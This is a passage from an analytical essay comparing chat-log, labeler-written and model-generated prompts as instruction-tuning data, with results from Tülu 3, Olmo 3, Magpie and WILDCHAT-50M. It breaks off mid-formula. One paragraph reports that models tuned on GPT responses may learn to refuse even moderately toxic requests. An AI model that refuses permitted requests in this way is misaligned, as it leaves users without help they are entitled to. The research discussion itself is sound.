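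Claude's usage figures depend on how conversations are classified. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* reports that coding was the top use in February 2026, at 35%. In Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), code and technical work make up only about a sixth of conversations, behind explanations and other conversational outputs, and written documents, at about a third each. These figures aren't directly comparable, because earlier editions matched each conversation to a task from O*NET, a US government database of what people do in their jobs, whereas the June edition classifies what Claude produced. If a programmer asks why a function fails and gets an explanation, the conversation could count as coding under the first method and as an explanation under the second. Some coding had also moved to Claude Code, Anthropic's separate product for programmers,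 which the June figures leave out.

*Where can AI be used?* (2026) also notes that OpenAI and Microsoft match conversations to broader O*NET activities than Anthropic does, and that each company chooses its own classifier model. Comparing one company's 24% with another's 15% is therefore rarely meaningful.

Hicke and Tomlinson avoid this problem by using the same model, GPT-4o-mini, to classify WildChat and private logs from Microsoft's Bing Copilot. They sampled about 12,000 Copilot users who appeared to be new in 2024, and compared light users, active on up to 10 days, with heavy users, active on 26 or more:

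| Subject | Bing Copilot, light users | Bing Copilot, heavy users | WildChat, light users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | 3.5% | 6.4% | 21.6% |
| Programming | 5.1% | 8.9% | 14.5% |
| Health and medicine | 6.5% | 8.0% | 4.7% |
| Computers and electronics | 9.5% | 5.6% | 2.9% |
| Home and car | 4.9% | 2.6% | 1.2% |
| Travel | 3.2% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| Mathematics and logic | 2.4% | 2.6% | 1.8% |

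Even people who used WildChat only a few times wrote more fiction and code than Copilot's heaviest users. Over all 30 subjects, WildChat's distribution was closer to that of Copilot's heavy users (a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.19, where 0 means identical) than to that of its light users (0.28). Hicke and Tomlinson conclude that WildChat over-represents experienced "power" users.

Bing Copilot is an unusual basis for comparison, however, because it is part of a search engine. Fact lookups fell from 62.4% of its conversations at the start of the study to 49.2% at the end. Some people typed the name of a website they wanted to visit, which almost nobody did in WildChat. ChatGPT's users may fall somewhere between Bing Copilot's and WildChat's.

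Anthropic describes WildChat's bias differently, as a skew towards casual and creative use. The two descriptions are compatible because WildChat has a lot of both fiction and code. It looks technical compared with a search engine and playful compared with Claude, which many people use for work. Anthropic found that some classification questions that worked well on WildChat produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic because the two differ. Outside groups in its pilot had tested the questions on WildChat, where they could read the conversations and check the labels.

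How people came to contribute to each dataset explains much of this. WildChat's users came through a Hugging Face page that offered free access to GPT-4 when ChatGPT users had to pay for it. Hugging Face is little known outside machine learning. ShareGPT users tended to share chats they wanted to show off, and visitors to the LMSYS site tended to test the models. Yan and colleagues add that each commercial platform develops its own strengths and habits of use, so a log from one plain interface can't show how people behave across products.

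The companies' reports avoid these selection effects, but outsiders can't check them. "There is no independent source to corroborate it," Anka Reuel of Stanford told MIT Technology Review, in Guo's *We still don't know how people are really using AI*. Reuel co-leads the AI Observatory, which pools conversations from seven datasets to provide such a source. Pooling makes the conclusions less dependent on any one website, but it still leaves out people who never use such websites or never agree to share their conversations.

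For training, the two kinds of source could complement each other, since the reports contain shares without prompts and the logs contain prompts with the wrong shares. If category $c$ has share $p_c$ in a log and $q_c$ in the use a developer cares about, giving each prompt in that category the weight

$$w_c = \frac{q_c}{p_c}$$

corrects the proportions. To make WildChat's light users match Copilot's, a creative-writing prompt would get a weight of 3.5/21.6, or 0.16, and a travel prompt 3.2/0.6, or 5.3. But a sample of 10,000 WildChat prompts would include only about 60 on travel. Weighting them heavily makes the model practise the same 60 trips more often, and these would still be the trips that visitors to Hugging Face had in mind.

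### Automated prompts in WildChat-4.8M

Many conversations in WildChat-4.8M don't appear to involve a person typing. Hicke and Tomlinson call a conversation templated if at least 99 others begin with the same 500 characters. By that definition, 39% of the roughly 3.2 million conversations they examined are templated, and these come from only 774 templates. The ten most common templates account for over 15% of the dataset.

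The most frequent prompt, with 200,698 copies, sets up a chatbot called Zexy that talks to players of an online game. Another asks for film descriptions in Russian of at least 1,000 characters. A third, with 44,020 copies, asks for "synthetic data" that records different styles of thinking. Somebody was evidently using the free service to produce training data, so a collection known for organic prompts contains tens of thousands of requests for model-written data.

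All ten templates except the Midjourney one surged after September 2024, as did the number of conversations and apparent users, while the share of conversations from returning visitors dropped. Removing the templated conversations cut the spikes by more than half but left an implausible number of new users, probably because the 500-character rule misses shorter templates and ones that vary near the beginning. Hicke and Tomlinson therefore excluded everything from September 2024 onwards from their main analysis.

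Templated prompts may still be useful for training. The players who wrote to Zexy were presumably real people, so their messages could be organic even though a developer wrote the surrounding text. But counting each copy as a separate user request would make recipe formatting and game chat look like major public interests. A date cutoff also limits the cleaner part of WildChat to conversations from more than two years ago.

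### Requests to coding agents

Much of the use of language models has since moved to agents, which neither the category lists nor the chat logs cover. A coding agent handles a request by calling tools to read files, edit code and run tests, often taking many steps before it replies. In *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues studied 13.5 million U.S. sessions with GitHub Copilot's coding agent from the first week of June 2026.

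The median session had 3 user messages, 15 model calls and 13 tool uses. The means were much higher, at about 6 messages, 41 calls and 44 tool uses, because some sessions ran for hours. Only 13% of the model calls came directly from a user's message. The agent made the other 87% itself, usually to process what a tool had returned.

Most of the text the model receives in such a session is therefore code, search results and error messages that no labeler or user typed. A labeler can make up the opening request, but the rest requires a real codebase and working tools. Chat logs are limited in a different way, because users paste in error messages by hand, try the fixes themselves and then report back.

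Liu and colleagues didn't collect any prompt text, so their data show how these sessions are structured but not which tasks people delegate. Anthropic provides a comparison for one task outside programming, having Claude write a blog post or article. The median conversation in its chat and office products went back and forth 13 times, while the median Claude Code session that produced a post or article contained a single message from a person.

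## What did models learn from each open dataset?

In 2023, a model tuned on ShareGPT scored far higher than one tuned on Dolly, but most of the gap came from one test whose judge favours long answers. In later experiments with mixtures of datasets, WildChat mainly improved replies to open-ended requests, while prompts written to teach a particular skill did more to improve that skill. In nearly all of these experiments, the datasets differed in their responses as well as their prompts.

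### Twelve datasets, one pretrained model

For *How Far Can Camels Go?*, Wang and colleagues tuned separate copies of LLaMA, a pretrained model from Meta, on each of twelve public datasets. They tested the 13-billion-parameter copies on five benchmarks with fixed answers and on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 open-ended requests. For AlpacaEval, GPT-4 compared each reply with one from Davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, and the score is the win rate. The table gives the results for Dolly, OpenAssistant and ShareGPT:

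| Test | Untuned LLaMA | Dolly | OpenAssistant | ShareGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge (MMLU) | 42.3 | 45.6 | 43.3 | 49.3 |
| School mathematics (GSM) | 14.5 | 18.0 | 15.0 | 27.0 |
| Reasoning (Big-Bench-Hard) | 39.3 | 28.4 | 39.6 | 40.4 |
| Questions in 11 languages (TyDiQA) | 43.2 | 46.5 | 33.4 | 30.5 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 28.6 | 31.0 | 31.9 | 34.1 |
| Open-ended requests (AlpacaEval) | – | 13.7 | 58.1 | 70.5 |
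| Average of all six | – | 30.5 | 36.9 | 42.0 |
| Average without AlpacaEval | 33.6 | 33.9 | 32.6 | 36.3 |

The model tuned on ShareGPT scored 11.5 points higher than the one tuned on Dolly when averaged across all six tests, but AlpacaEval alone contributed 9.5 of those points. Averaged across the other five tests, the lead was 2.4 points, and the model tuned on OpenAssistant scored below the Dolly model and slightly below the untuned model. The ShareGPT model still did better than the Dolly model on knowledge and mathematics, though the mathematics test had only 200 questions, of which the ShareGPT model answered 54 correctly and the Dolly model 36.

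No dataset led to the best score on every test. FLAN V2, the collection of academic tasks, produced the highest knowledge score (50.6) and the lowest AlpacaEval score (3.2). A dataset of worked solutions raised the mathematics score to 40.0, compared with 27.0 for ShareGPT.

### Where Dolly did better

Dolly's clearest gain was on TyDiQA, a multilingual test of answering questions about a given passage. Training on Dolly raised the untuned model's score by 3.3 points, while training on ShareGPT lowered it by 12.7. Wang and colleagues suggest that models forget other languages when their training data contains little text in them. That explanation doesn't fit these three datasets well, because Dolly is entirely in English and still raised the score, while OpenAssistant includes many languages and lowered it by almost ten points.

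Answer length is a better explanation. TyDiQA uses an F1 score, which measures how many words the model's answer shares with a short reference answer. If the correct answer is two words long, a model that gives just those words scores 1, but one that puts them in a ten-word sentence scores 0.33 because only a fifth of its words match. Responses average 91 tokens in Dolly, 213 in OpenAssistant and 358 in ShareGPT, so a model that learned to give explanations from ShareGPT could lose points even when its answers are correct.

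The reasoning tests show a similar pattern. On Big-Bench-Hard, the ShareGPT model beat the Dolly model by 40.4 to 28.4 when the worked examples spelled out the reasoning, but lost by 23.1 to 32.3 when they showed only the answers. On school mathematics, the same change turned ShareGPT's nine-point lead into a one-point deficit, a difference of two questions. Its advantage seems to depend on having room to write out the steps, a habit that a model learns from the responses in its training data.

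Dolly's prompts may have helped too. Databricks had employees write requests to extract information from a text, which is close to the TyDiQA task. The scores don't separate the effect of these prompts from the effect of short answers.

### The same prompts with better answers

Dolly and ShareGPT differ in size and in who wrote the responses, as well as in who wrote the prompts. Dolly has about 15,000 short exchanges, while Wang and colleagues' copy of ShareGPT has about 169,000 pieces of conversation, averaging 3.2 exchanges each. The ShareGPT responses total roughly 190 million tokens, compared with 1.4 million for Dolly. Each model made two passes through its dataset, so the ShareGPT model trained on far more text.

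GPT-4, the judge, also favoured the kind of answer that models learn from ShareGPT. Across the 13-billion-parameter models, win rate correlated at 0.96 with the average number of unique tokens in a model's replies. Wang and colleagues doubt that GPT-4 was merely counting tokens, because it does well on other tasks. But a model could apparently gain a lot on this test by writing longer, more varied replies.

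Human judgments didn't always agree with GPT-4's. Wang and colleagues tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on a mixture of human-written datasets, including Dolly and OpenAssistant. They tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on the same mixture plus three datasets with responses from OpenAI's models. The smaller model had the higher win rate on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 was the judge, 48.6% against 43.4%. But 18 researchers and students who judged replies to 332 requests found the larger model's acceptable more often.

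Replacing the answers to Alpaca's prompts with GPT-4's, while keeping the prompts the same, raised the AlpacaEval win rate from about 22% to 63%. That 41-point gain is almost three quarters as large as the gap between Dolly and ShareGPT. Scores on the other tests changed less. Programming scores rose from 29.9 to 36.6 and mathematics scores from 9.5 to 16.5, while TyDiQA scores fell from 31.1 to 23.5, as the length explanation would predict.

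Part of the 41-point gain comes from AlpacaEval's baseline. AlpacaEval compares every model's answers with those of Davinci-003, which also wrote the answers in Alpaca, so a model trained to imitate them could hardly have won more than half the time. The gain might also be smaller with prompts from users or labelers.

Dolly is a poor stand-in for labeler-written data in general, which is another reason not to credit users' prompts for ShareGPT's score. People wrote both the prompts and the responses in OpenAssistant, as they did in Dolly, but the model trained on OpenAssistant scored 58.1% on AlpacaEval, while the one trained on Dolly scored 13.7%. That gap is more than three times the gap between OpenAssistant and ShareGPT. OpenAssistant had some advantage on the test because 188 of the 805 requests came from its own evaluation set, but those are less than a quarter of the total.

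Changing the responses also had a large effect on safety. Wang and colleagues gave the models prompts designed to draw out hateful text about particular groups. A classifier flagged 82.6% of the untuned model's replies, 78.9% of the Dolly model's, 5.2% of the OpenAssistant model's and 2.5% of the ShareGPT model's. For models trained on Alpaca's prompts, the rate was 58.1% with the older answers and 1.2% with GPT-4's. Wang and colleagues suspect that models trained on GPT responses learned to refuse anything even moderately toxic. OpenAssistant's result shows that a model can reach a low rate without training on users' prompts or a chatbot's answers.

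### WildLlama

Zhao and colleagues tested WildChat as training data by tuning Llama-2 7B on the conversations they had collected up to mid-July 2023. They trained this model, WildLlama, with the same code and settings as Vicuna, the chatbot trained on ShareGPT. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 scores replies out of 10, WildLlama averaged 6.35, compared with 6.13 for Vicuna and 6.26 for Llama-2 Chat, Meta's tuned version of Llama-2. GPT-3.5, which supplied most of WildChat's responses, scored 7.94.

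These results provide little evidence about labelers' prompts, because WildLlama and Vicuna were both trained on users' prompts with a chatbot's answers. Comparing them mostly tests one chat log against another. MT-Bench also has only 80 questions, each with a follow-up, so a difference of 0.2 is hard to interpret. In direct comparisons, GPT-4 preferred WildLlama to Vicuna 31% of the time, preferred Vicuna 20% of the time and called the rest ties.

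Llama-2 Chat differs in more ways, because Meta also trained it with reinforcement learning. WildLlama scored higher on opening questions (6.80 to 6.41) but lower on follow-ups (5.90 to 6.12), and it lost more direct comparisons than it won. Still, training on a raw log, without careful selection of conversations, was enough to make a competitive small chatbot in 2023.

### Removing WildChat from Tülu 3

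Developers now rarely train on a single dataset, so it is more useful to know what each one adds to a mixture. An *ablation* tests this by retraining the model with one dataset removed. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) ran several ablations in *Tülu 3* on the mixture of 939,344 prompts with responses used to tune Llama 3.1 8B. Tülu 3 is an open set of models, data and training methods from the Allen Institute for AI, which also worked on WildChat.

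The mixture contains 100,000 conversations from WildChat, all with GPT-4's original answers. It also contains about 285,000 *persona* prompts, meant to teach particular skills. To make them, Lambert and colleagues gave GPT-4o a short description of a person, such as a machine learning researcher, and asked for a problem that suited that person. Varying the descriptions kept GPT-4o from repeating itself.

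The table shows selected scores after each removal, and the average covers twelve scores. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as how many paragraphs to write. AlpacaEval 2 is a newer version of AlpacaEval that corrects for reply length.

| Removed | Share of mixture | Average | AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval | Mathematics (MATH) | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
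| Nothing | – | 60.1 | 12.4 | 72.8 | 31.5 | 93.1 |
| WildChat | 11% | 58.9 | 7.5 | 70.1 | 31.8 | 95.2 |
| Persona prompts | 30% | 58.6 | 13.5 | 53.6 | 30.1 | 93.9 |
| Mathematics data | 36% | 58.2 | 12.0 | 70.6 | 23.5 | 93.5 |
| Safety data | 12% | 58.0 | 12.4 | 71.0 | 32.6 | 74.7 |

Removing WildChat lowered ten of the twelve scores. AlpacaEval 2 fell the most, by 4.9 points, and the other eleven scores fell by 0.9 points on average. Removing the persona prompts mainly affected IFEval, which dropped by 19.2 points. That drop accounts for the whole fall in the average score, and eight of the other scores rose slightly.

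The IFEval result overstates the benefit of the persona prompts. Lambert and colleagues based their instruction-following prompts on the 25 types of constraint that IFEval tests, so the model practised the kinds of instruction it was later tested on. A model can do well on those without being equally good at others. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a later family of models from the same institute, reports that its 7-billion-parameter Instruct model scored 81.7 on IFEval after supervised fine-tuning, but 27.4 on IFBench, a set of constraints kept out of development. IFBench may be harder, but the gap is very large.

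Training the same model twice on the same data can give different scores, because a random seed determines details such as the order of the examples. Lambert and colleagues trained the full 8-billion-parameter model with five seeds and got averages from 59.8 to 60.1. The drop to 58.9 after removing WildChat is therefore probably more than chance. But the table uses the best of the five runs, 60.1, as the baseline, which makes every removal look slightly worse than it was. Compared with the mean of the five runs, removing WildChat lowered the score by about 1.0 point instead of 1.2.

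The larger model, with 70 billion parameters, was much less stable. Three seeds gave averages of 70.0, 71.8 and 72.6. That 2.6-point spread is larger than any drop in the table, so removing a dataset from a single run at that size would have shown very little about the dataset's effect.

These ablations also changed more than the mix of prompts. Each removal shrank the training set by between 11% and 36%, and Lambert and colleagues found that their models generally improved with more data. Removing WildChat also removed 100,000 answers written by GPT-4. AlpacaEval 2 corrects for length, so its score is less likely to have fallen just because replies got shorter, but the model may have lost other aspects of GPT-4's style that raised the score.

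Lambert and colleagues didn't remove the labeler-written datasets separately, which is the larger omission for a comparison with labelers. The mixture includes 9,500 prompts from No Robots and 7,132 from OpenAssistant, together less than 2% of the total. Removing so few might not have changed the average more than a different seed would. Removing Aya would have been more informative because it contributed 100,000 prompts, as many as WildChat, although most of its effect might be on languages that these benchmarks don't cover.

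Lambert and colleagues also used WildChat in the next stage, *preference tuning*, where the model learns from pairs of better and worse responses to the same prompt. Adding WildChat prompts generally helped, but adding more didn't always improve results. Their best mixture for the 8-billion-parameter model had about 28,000 WildChat prompts, including some that GPT-4 selected because they contained explicit constraints. For the 70-billion-parameter model, they added another 83,000.

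### Adding WildChat to Olmo 3

The Olmo 3 models use more WildChat data and less labeler-written data. The fine-tuning mixture for the Instruct version, which is meant for ordinary chat, contains 2,152,112 prompts. WildChat supplies 302,406, or 14%, and is the second-largest source after a set of reasoning problems with checkable answers. The mixture also includes 7,132 prompts from OpenAssistant and 99,987 from Aya, but no longer includes No Robots. Much of the rest targets skills such as mathematics, coding and using tools.

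To choose the mixture, the developers of Olmo 3 added data instead of removing it. They started with a base of 100,000 examples, added up to 100,000 from one source at a time, and used each combination to tune OLMo 2, an earlier model. The table gives some of the results:

| Added to the base | Average of eight tests | AlpacaEval | IFEval | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 29.0 | 5.8 | 61.7 | 30.1 |
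| WildChat | 30.9 | 19.2 | 59.7 | 32.2 |
| Instruction-following prompts | 30.7 | 5.5 | 74.1 | 42.2 |
| FLAN | 30.3 | 5.8 | 60.3 | 34.7 |
| Mathematics | 29.3 | 5.4 | 54.0 | 39.7 |
| Aya | 29.1 | 4.9 | 60.3 | 31.4 |

Adding WildChat raised the AlpacaEval score by 13.4 points, more than tripling it, and no other addition brought the score above 6.8. The other seven tests improved by only 0.3 points on average, so they show less sign of the broad benefit that Tülu 3's ablation suggested. The AlpacaEval gain is far too large to be evaluation noise, because scores had a standard deviation of about 1.2 points when the developers evaluated models repeatedly. That figure doesn't include the variation from retraining a model, but this is unlikely to change the conclusion.

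The responses may again explain part of the improvement. For the Instruct models, the developers replaced older answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with new ones from GPT-4.1. If the added WildChat data already had these new answers, the model was also learning from better responses.

A second experiment, for Olmo 3's Think models, which reason at length before answering, varied the response model less. The base was 100,000 mathematics, coding and science examples. The reasoning model DeepSeek R1 wrote the responses for WildChat, OpenAssistant, Aya and the safety prompts. Adding WildChat and OpenAssistant together to the base raised the AlpacaEval score from 19.0 to 38.5. Adding the safety prompts instead raised it to 33.0, and adding Aya raised it to 30.2.

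Most of the improvement therefore didn't depend on users' prompts, since any of these additions gave a model trained on technical problems some practice with other requests. The extra eight points over Aya could come from the users' prompts or from the language, since Aya's prompts are multilingual and AlpacaEval's are in English. Model-written instruction-following prompts averaged 45.9 overall, compared with 44.2 for WildChat and OpenAssistant, though a different model wrote their responses.

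The developers also had reservations about WildChat. They found that their models behaved better when they removed or reduced irrelevant requests, such as simple greetings and requests for images, though they judged this informally on a hand-built internal benchmark. They decided early on to limit WildChat to 35% of the prompts for preference tuning, apparently because of what they had seen while reading its prompts. Its share of the final preference data was 12%.

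### Open recipes in 2026

Open recipes from 2026 still reuse existing prompts. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) kept Olmo 3's Instruct data unchanged for a model with a different architecture, so its results aren't a new test of the prompts. *Rufus-Air* (2026) relied on public fine-tuning datasets, many of them unchanged, and commissioned no new human annotation. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) used 3.7 million text samples. It gave more weight than its predecessor to instruction following, mathematics and code, and added newer multilingual chat data.

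The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a more selective use of WildChat. Beam's developers wanted the log's range of requests, so they discarded the original answers and used heavily filtered user prompts to start model-written conversations. Because WildChat contains so many copies of the same templates, they kept at most three identical prompts from each cluster. Such choices show what developers find useful, but they are weaker evidence than an ablation, since convenience and licences also influence which datasets people use.

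## Does the difference remain when one model writes all the answers?

In 2025, models tuned on users' prompts scored 0.6 to 0.7 points higher on MT-Bench's ten-point scale than models tuned on model-written prompts, even when the same model had answered both sets. This is better evidence that prompts matter in themselves than any comparison of whole datasets. But we can infer little from it about labeler-written prompts, because none of the experiments below compares them with users' prompts in this way.

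### Holding the response model fixed

To isolate the effect of the prompts, researchers need to tune copies of one pretrained model with the same settings, on equally many examples, with one model writing every response. Only the source of the prompts should differ. Write $S(D, r)$ for the score of a model tuned on prompts from distribution $D$ with responses from $r$. The effect of replacing labelers' prompts with users' prompts is then

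$$\Delta(r) = S(D_{\text{user}}, r) - S(D_{\text{labeler}}, r).$$

The comparison of Dolly with ShareGPT changed $D$ and $r$ together, while the comparison of Alpaca's old and new answers changed only $r$.

Even this design has limitations. A model writes longer answers to requests for essays than to trivia questions, so datasets with equal numbers of examples can still contain unequal amounts of training text. If the researchers discard poor answers, they also discard the prompts that were hard for the response model. And $\Delta$ may depend on $r$, since difficult prompts could be less useful for training if a weak response model answers them wrongly. A good test would therefore use at least two response models.

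### Magpie's lead over the chat logs

Much of the case for doing without people's prompts comes from *Magpie* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024). A chat model's input contains markers that show where the user's message starts and ends. Xu and colleagues gave Llama-3-Instruct, Meta's chat model, only the marker that opens the user's turn. The model continued with a message a user might send, such as "How do you handle stress and overwhelm?" They then had the same model answer it, and repeated the process to produce four million examples.

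It's a little surprising that this works, since instruction tuning usually masks the prompt and so doesn't train a model to write one. Xu and colleagues suspect that models keep some implicit memory of the prompts they were trained on. If so, Magpie's prompts partly reflect Meta's private training data, including whatever labelers or users contributed to it.

Xu and colleagues tuned Llama-3-8B on Magpie and on several older datasets. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and win rates on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user queries:

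| Prompts | Response model | Conversations | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT | ChatGPT | 112,000 | 9.7 | 6.5 |
| WildChat | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 652,000 | 14.6 | 8.7 |
| Magpie | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 300,000 | 22.7 | 14.9 |
| Magpie | Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 300,000 | 15.0 | 13.7 |

In this comparison, ShareGPT and WildChat kept their original answers from OpenAI's models, while Llama answered Magpie's prompts. Because different models wrote the answers, Magpie's lead can't show that model-written prompts are better than users' prompts.

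Xu and colleagues also had a Qwen model of similar ability answer the same Magpie prompts, and the AlpacaEval 2 score fell by 7.7 points. That cut Magpie's lead over WildChat from eight points to 0.4, which is well within the margin of error. They nevertheless concluded that Magpie's success depends little on the response model. The Arena-Hard results support this better, since Magpie kept five points of its six-point lead there. But Qwen's answers also differ from WildChat's, so neither test shows which prompts were better.

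Another experiment in the same paper suggests that prompts can matter a great deal. Xu and colleagues used Llama-3-8B-Instruct to make 100,000 examples with Self-Instruct, an older method that builds on a few seed tasks, and compared them with 100,000 from Magpie. The model trained on the Magpie examples scored 20.2 on AlpacaEval 2, while the one trained on the Self-Instruct examples scored 7.2. Xu and colleagues attribute the gap to the seed tasks, which they say kept the new prompts too similar to one another. However, in Self-Instruct the model also sees sample answers, so the style of the responses probably changed as well.

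### Users' prompts with new answers

Ma, Mizuki and colleagues (2025) tested users' prompts more fairly in *Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models*. They started with LMSYS-Chat-1M, removed the toxic conversations, kept only the opening messages and dropped duplicates, which left 453,889 prompts. They discarded the original answers and had two newer models, Meta's Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Google's Gemma-2-27B-IT, each answer every prompt.

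Magpie datasets already existed with prompts and responses from those same two models, so Ma and colleagues could match the response model. They also matched the number of examples, and tuned Llama-3.1-8B on each set. The scores are from MT-Bench:

| Response model | Examples | Magpie's prompts | Users' prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct | 49,052 | 5.61 | 6.20 |
| Gemma-2-27B-IT | 200,000 | 5.82 | 6.50 |

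Ma and colleagues sampled five sets of answers from each tuned model, and the scores varied by about 0.1 between samples. The gaps of 0.59 and 0.68 are larger than that, though the 0.1 doesn't include variation from retraining a model.

In another comparison, with 300,000 examples per set, users' prompts led by only 0.14. Different models wrote the answers in that comparison, a 70-billion-parameter Llama for Magpie's prompts and the 405-billion-parameter one for the users'. The Magpie set also included follow-up turns, which probably helped it because half of MT-Bench consists of follow-ups.

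Ma and colleagues had a model rate the answers to the users' prompts and kept the top-rated 11% of pairs, or 49,052 examples. Magpie's developers had also selected their filtered sets by rating. Some of the lead may therefore come from having more candidates to choose from, so the matched results are less convincing than they would be if the users' prompts had been drawn at random.

The paper's broader claim is that users' prompts did better on three of four pretrained models, but the comparisons behind it are less controlled. The users' set was 50% larger than the multi-turn Magpie set and had answers from a bigger model. On Qwen-2.5-7B, the users' prompts with answers from the largest Llama scored 7.10, against 5.61 for the Magpie set. On Gemma-2-9B, the scores were 6.79 and 6.47.

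The exception was OLMo-2-13B, which scored higher when tuned on Magpie (6.85) than on users' prompts (6.49). The version tuned on users' prompts was better on opening questions (7.50 to 7.16) but much worse on follow-ups (5.39 to 6.50). Ma and colleagues had kept only the first message of each conversation, so their data contained no follow-ups. The experiment therefore didn't test training on users' follow-ups, which may be the part of a chat log that labelers find hardest to imitate.

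### The same prompts in Japanese

Ma and colleagues then machine-translated the users' prompts into Japanese and had the same two models answer them. They compared the resulting data with a Japanese version of Self-Instruct, for which GPT-4 wrote both prompts and responses. Llama-3.1-8B, trained on 52,002 examples from each dataset in turn, scored 5.15 on a Japanese MT-Bench with the translated prompts and 3.85 with the GPT-4 data. Two other models improved by 0.7 and 1.2 points.

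Gemma had answered the translated prompts, though, so these gains mix the effects of prompt and response. When Ma and colleagues kept the full set of translated prompts and changed only the response model, all five pretrained models scored higher with Gemma's answers than with Llama's, by 0.6 to 1.35 points. In English, Llama's answers had led to higher scores.

Translated prompts also aren't quite the same as organic Japanese prompts. They came from visitors to an American research site, who are unlikely to have asked much about Japanese taxes or school entrance exams. The tuned models handled role-play and science well but struggled with questions about Japanese history and manners. Ma and colleagues attribute this weakness to missing knowledge, and found that further pretraining on Japanese text helped.

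### The same prompts with many response models

Feuer and Hegde (2025) did the reverse experiment on a much larger scale in *WILDCHAT-50M*. They kept WildChat's prompts and had more than 50 open models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 104 billion parameters, answer them in over a million conversations each. Generating the answers took about 10,000 hours of GPU time.

To see what difference the answers made, they tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 250,000 conversations from each of six response models:

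| Response model | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval | Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 6.86 | 41.0 | 37% | 30% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.26 | 21.1 | 38% | 33% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 6.23 | 24.9 | 34% | 31% |
| Jamba-1.5-Mini | 6.05 | 25.1 | 26% | 29% |
| Command R+ (104B) | 6.05 | 13.4 | 28% | 32% |
| Qwen2-7B | 6.03 | 17.3 | 29% | 30% |

When six models answered the same user prompts, AlpacaEval 2 scores after tuning on their answers ranged from 13.4 to 41.0, while knowledge scores barely changed. Size was a poor guide to which model would write the most useful answers, since tuning on the largest model's answers led to the lowest AlpacaEval 2 score.

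Style seems to explain a lot of this. In its answers to MT-Bench, Qwen2.5-72B used bold type 741 times, and the small model tuned on its responses used it 808 times. For Llama-3.3-70B and the small model tuned on its responses, the counts were 406 and 331. Both small models started from the same weights and trained on prompts from the same log, but each picked up the formatting of the model that wrote its responses. Factual accuracy didn't carry over as readily. When the judge, GPT-4o-mini, preferred Llama-3.3-70B's answer to one from the small model tuned on Qwen's responses, it often cited factual errors.

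Feuer and Hegde also found signs that a model learns better from responses written by a model from its own family. They describe these experiments as limited, but the effect could explain part of Magpie's drop when Qwen replaced Llama as the response model, because the model being tuned was also a Llama.

Adding more prompts helped only when the answers were good enough. With most of the models used to write answers, average scores kept rising up to 500,000 conversations, but they levelled off early with WildChat's original answers, which came mainly from GPT-3.5. Mixing answers from several models worked no better than using one model's answers alone.

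Feuer and Hegde kept every user message unchanged, so some conversations train models to respond to complaints about answers that are no longer there.

### Which effect is larger?

The next table sets the two effects side by side, using MT-Bench scores of models tuned from Llama-3.1-8B:

| What changed | What stayed the same | Difference | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magpie's prompts to users' | Llama-3.1-405B's responses | 0.59 | Ma and colleagues |
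| Magpie's prompts to users' | Gemma-2-27B's responses | 0.68 | Ma and colleagues |
| Original 2023 responses to Llama-3.1-405B's | Prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M | 2.67 | Ma and colleagues |
| Gemma-2-27B's responses to Llama-3.1-405B's | Prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M | 0.42 | Ma and colleagues |
| Worst to best of six response models | Prompts from WildChat | 0.83 | Feuer and Hegde |

Replacing old answers with new ones had about four times the effect of replacing model-written prompts with users'. But the old answers came from 25 models of mid-2023, many of them weak. Between two reasonably modern response models the difference is much smaller. Any two of Feuer and Hegde's six differ by 0.33 on average, and without Qwen2.5-72B the whole range shrinks to 0.23. (Their judge was a different GPT-4 model from Ma and colleagues', so the scales may not line up exactly.)

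On this test, a developer still using answers from 2023 would gain most by replacing them, while one choosing between two similar current models might gain more from better prompts. Answers would probably matter more on AlpacaEval 2, given the 28-point spread in Feuer and Hegde's results, but Ma and colleagues didn't run it.

### Can a model learn without any prompts?

Two studies from 2024 seem to suggest that prompts hardly matter. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) tuned models on the roughly 1,000 responses in LIMA after deleting the prompts. The models still followed instructions, and won about 43% of comparisons against copies tuned on both the prompts and the responses, where 50% would mean equal quality.

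The explanation seems to be that pretraining already teaches a model which answer goes with which question. Hewitt and colleagues gave untuned models a prompt, its real response and a response to another prompt. Llama-2-7B gave the real response a higher probability 80% of the time, slightly more often than after instruction tuning. An untuned model can rank a suitable answer above an unsuitable one, but other continuations, such as another question, are even more probable. Training on answers alone makes answers more probable in general.

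Next, they kept the prompts but restricted training to a single task. The table gives win rates against the same LIMA-tuned copies:

| Training data | Llama-2-7B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| LIMA's responses without prompts | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| School mathematics problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
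| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

When asked how US states got their names, a model tuned only on poems could explain in ordinary prose, while one tuned on chess games produced a chess game.

These results show that a model needs very little to start answering requests. Hewitt and colleagues wrote three rules that made Llama-2-7B stop sooner, repeat itself less and avoid or favour 15 particular tokens. With these rules and no training, it won 24.4% of comparisons against a model tuned on only 1,000 examples, but lost about three in four.

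They also don't show that it makes no difference which prompts a dataset contains. In the notation used earlier, a model tuned on responses alone learns the distribution

$$p(y) = \sum_x D(x)\, r(y \mid x),$$

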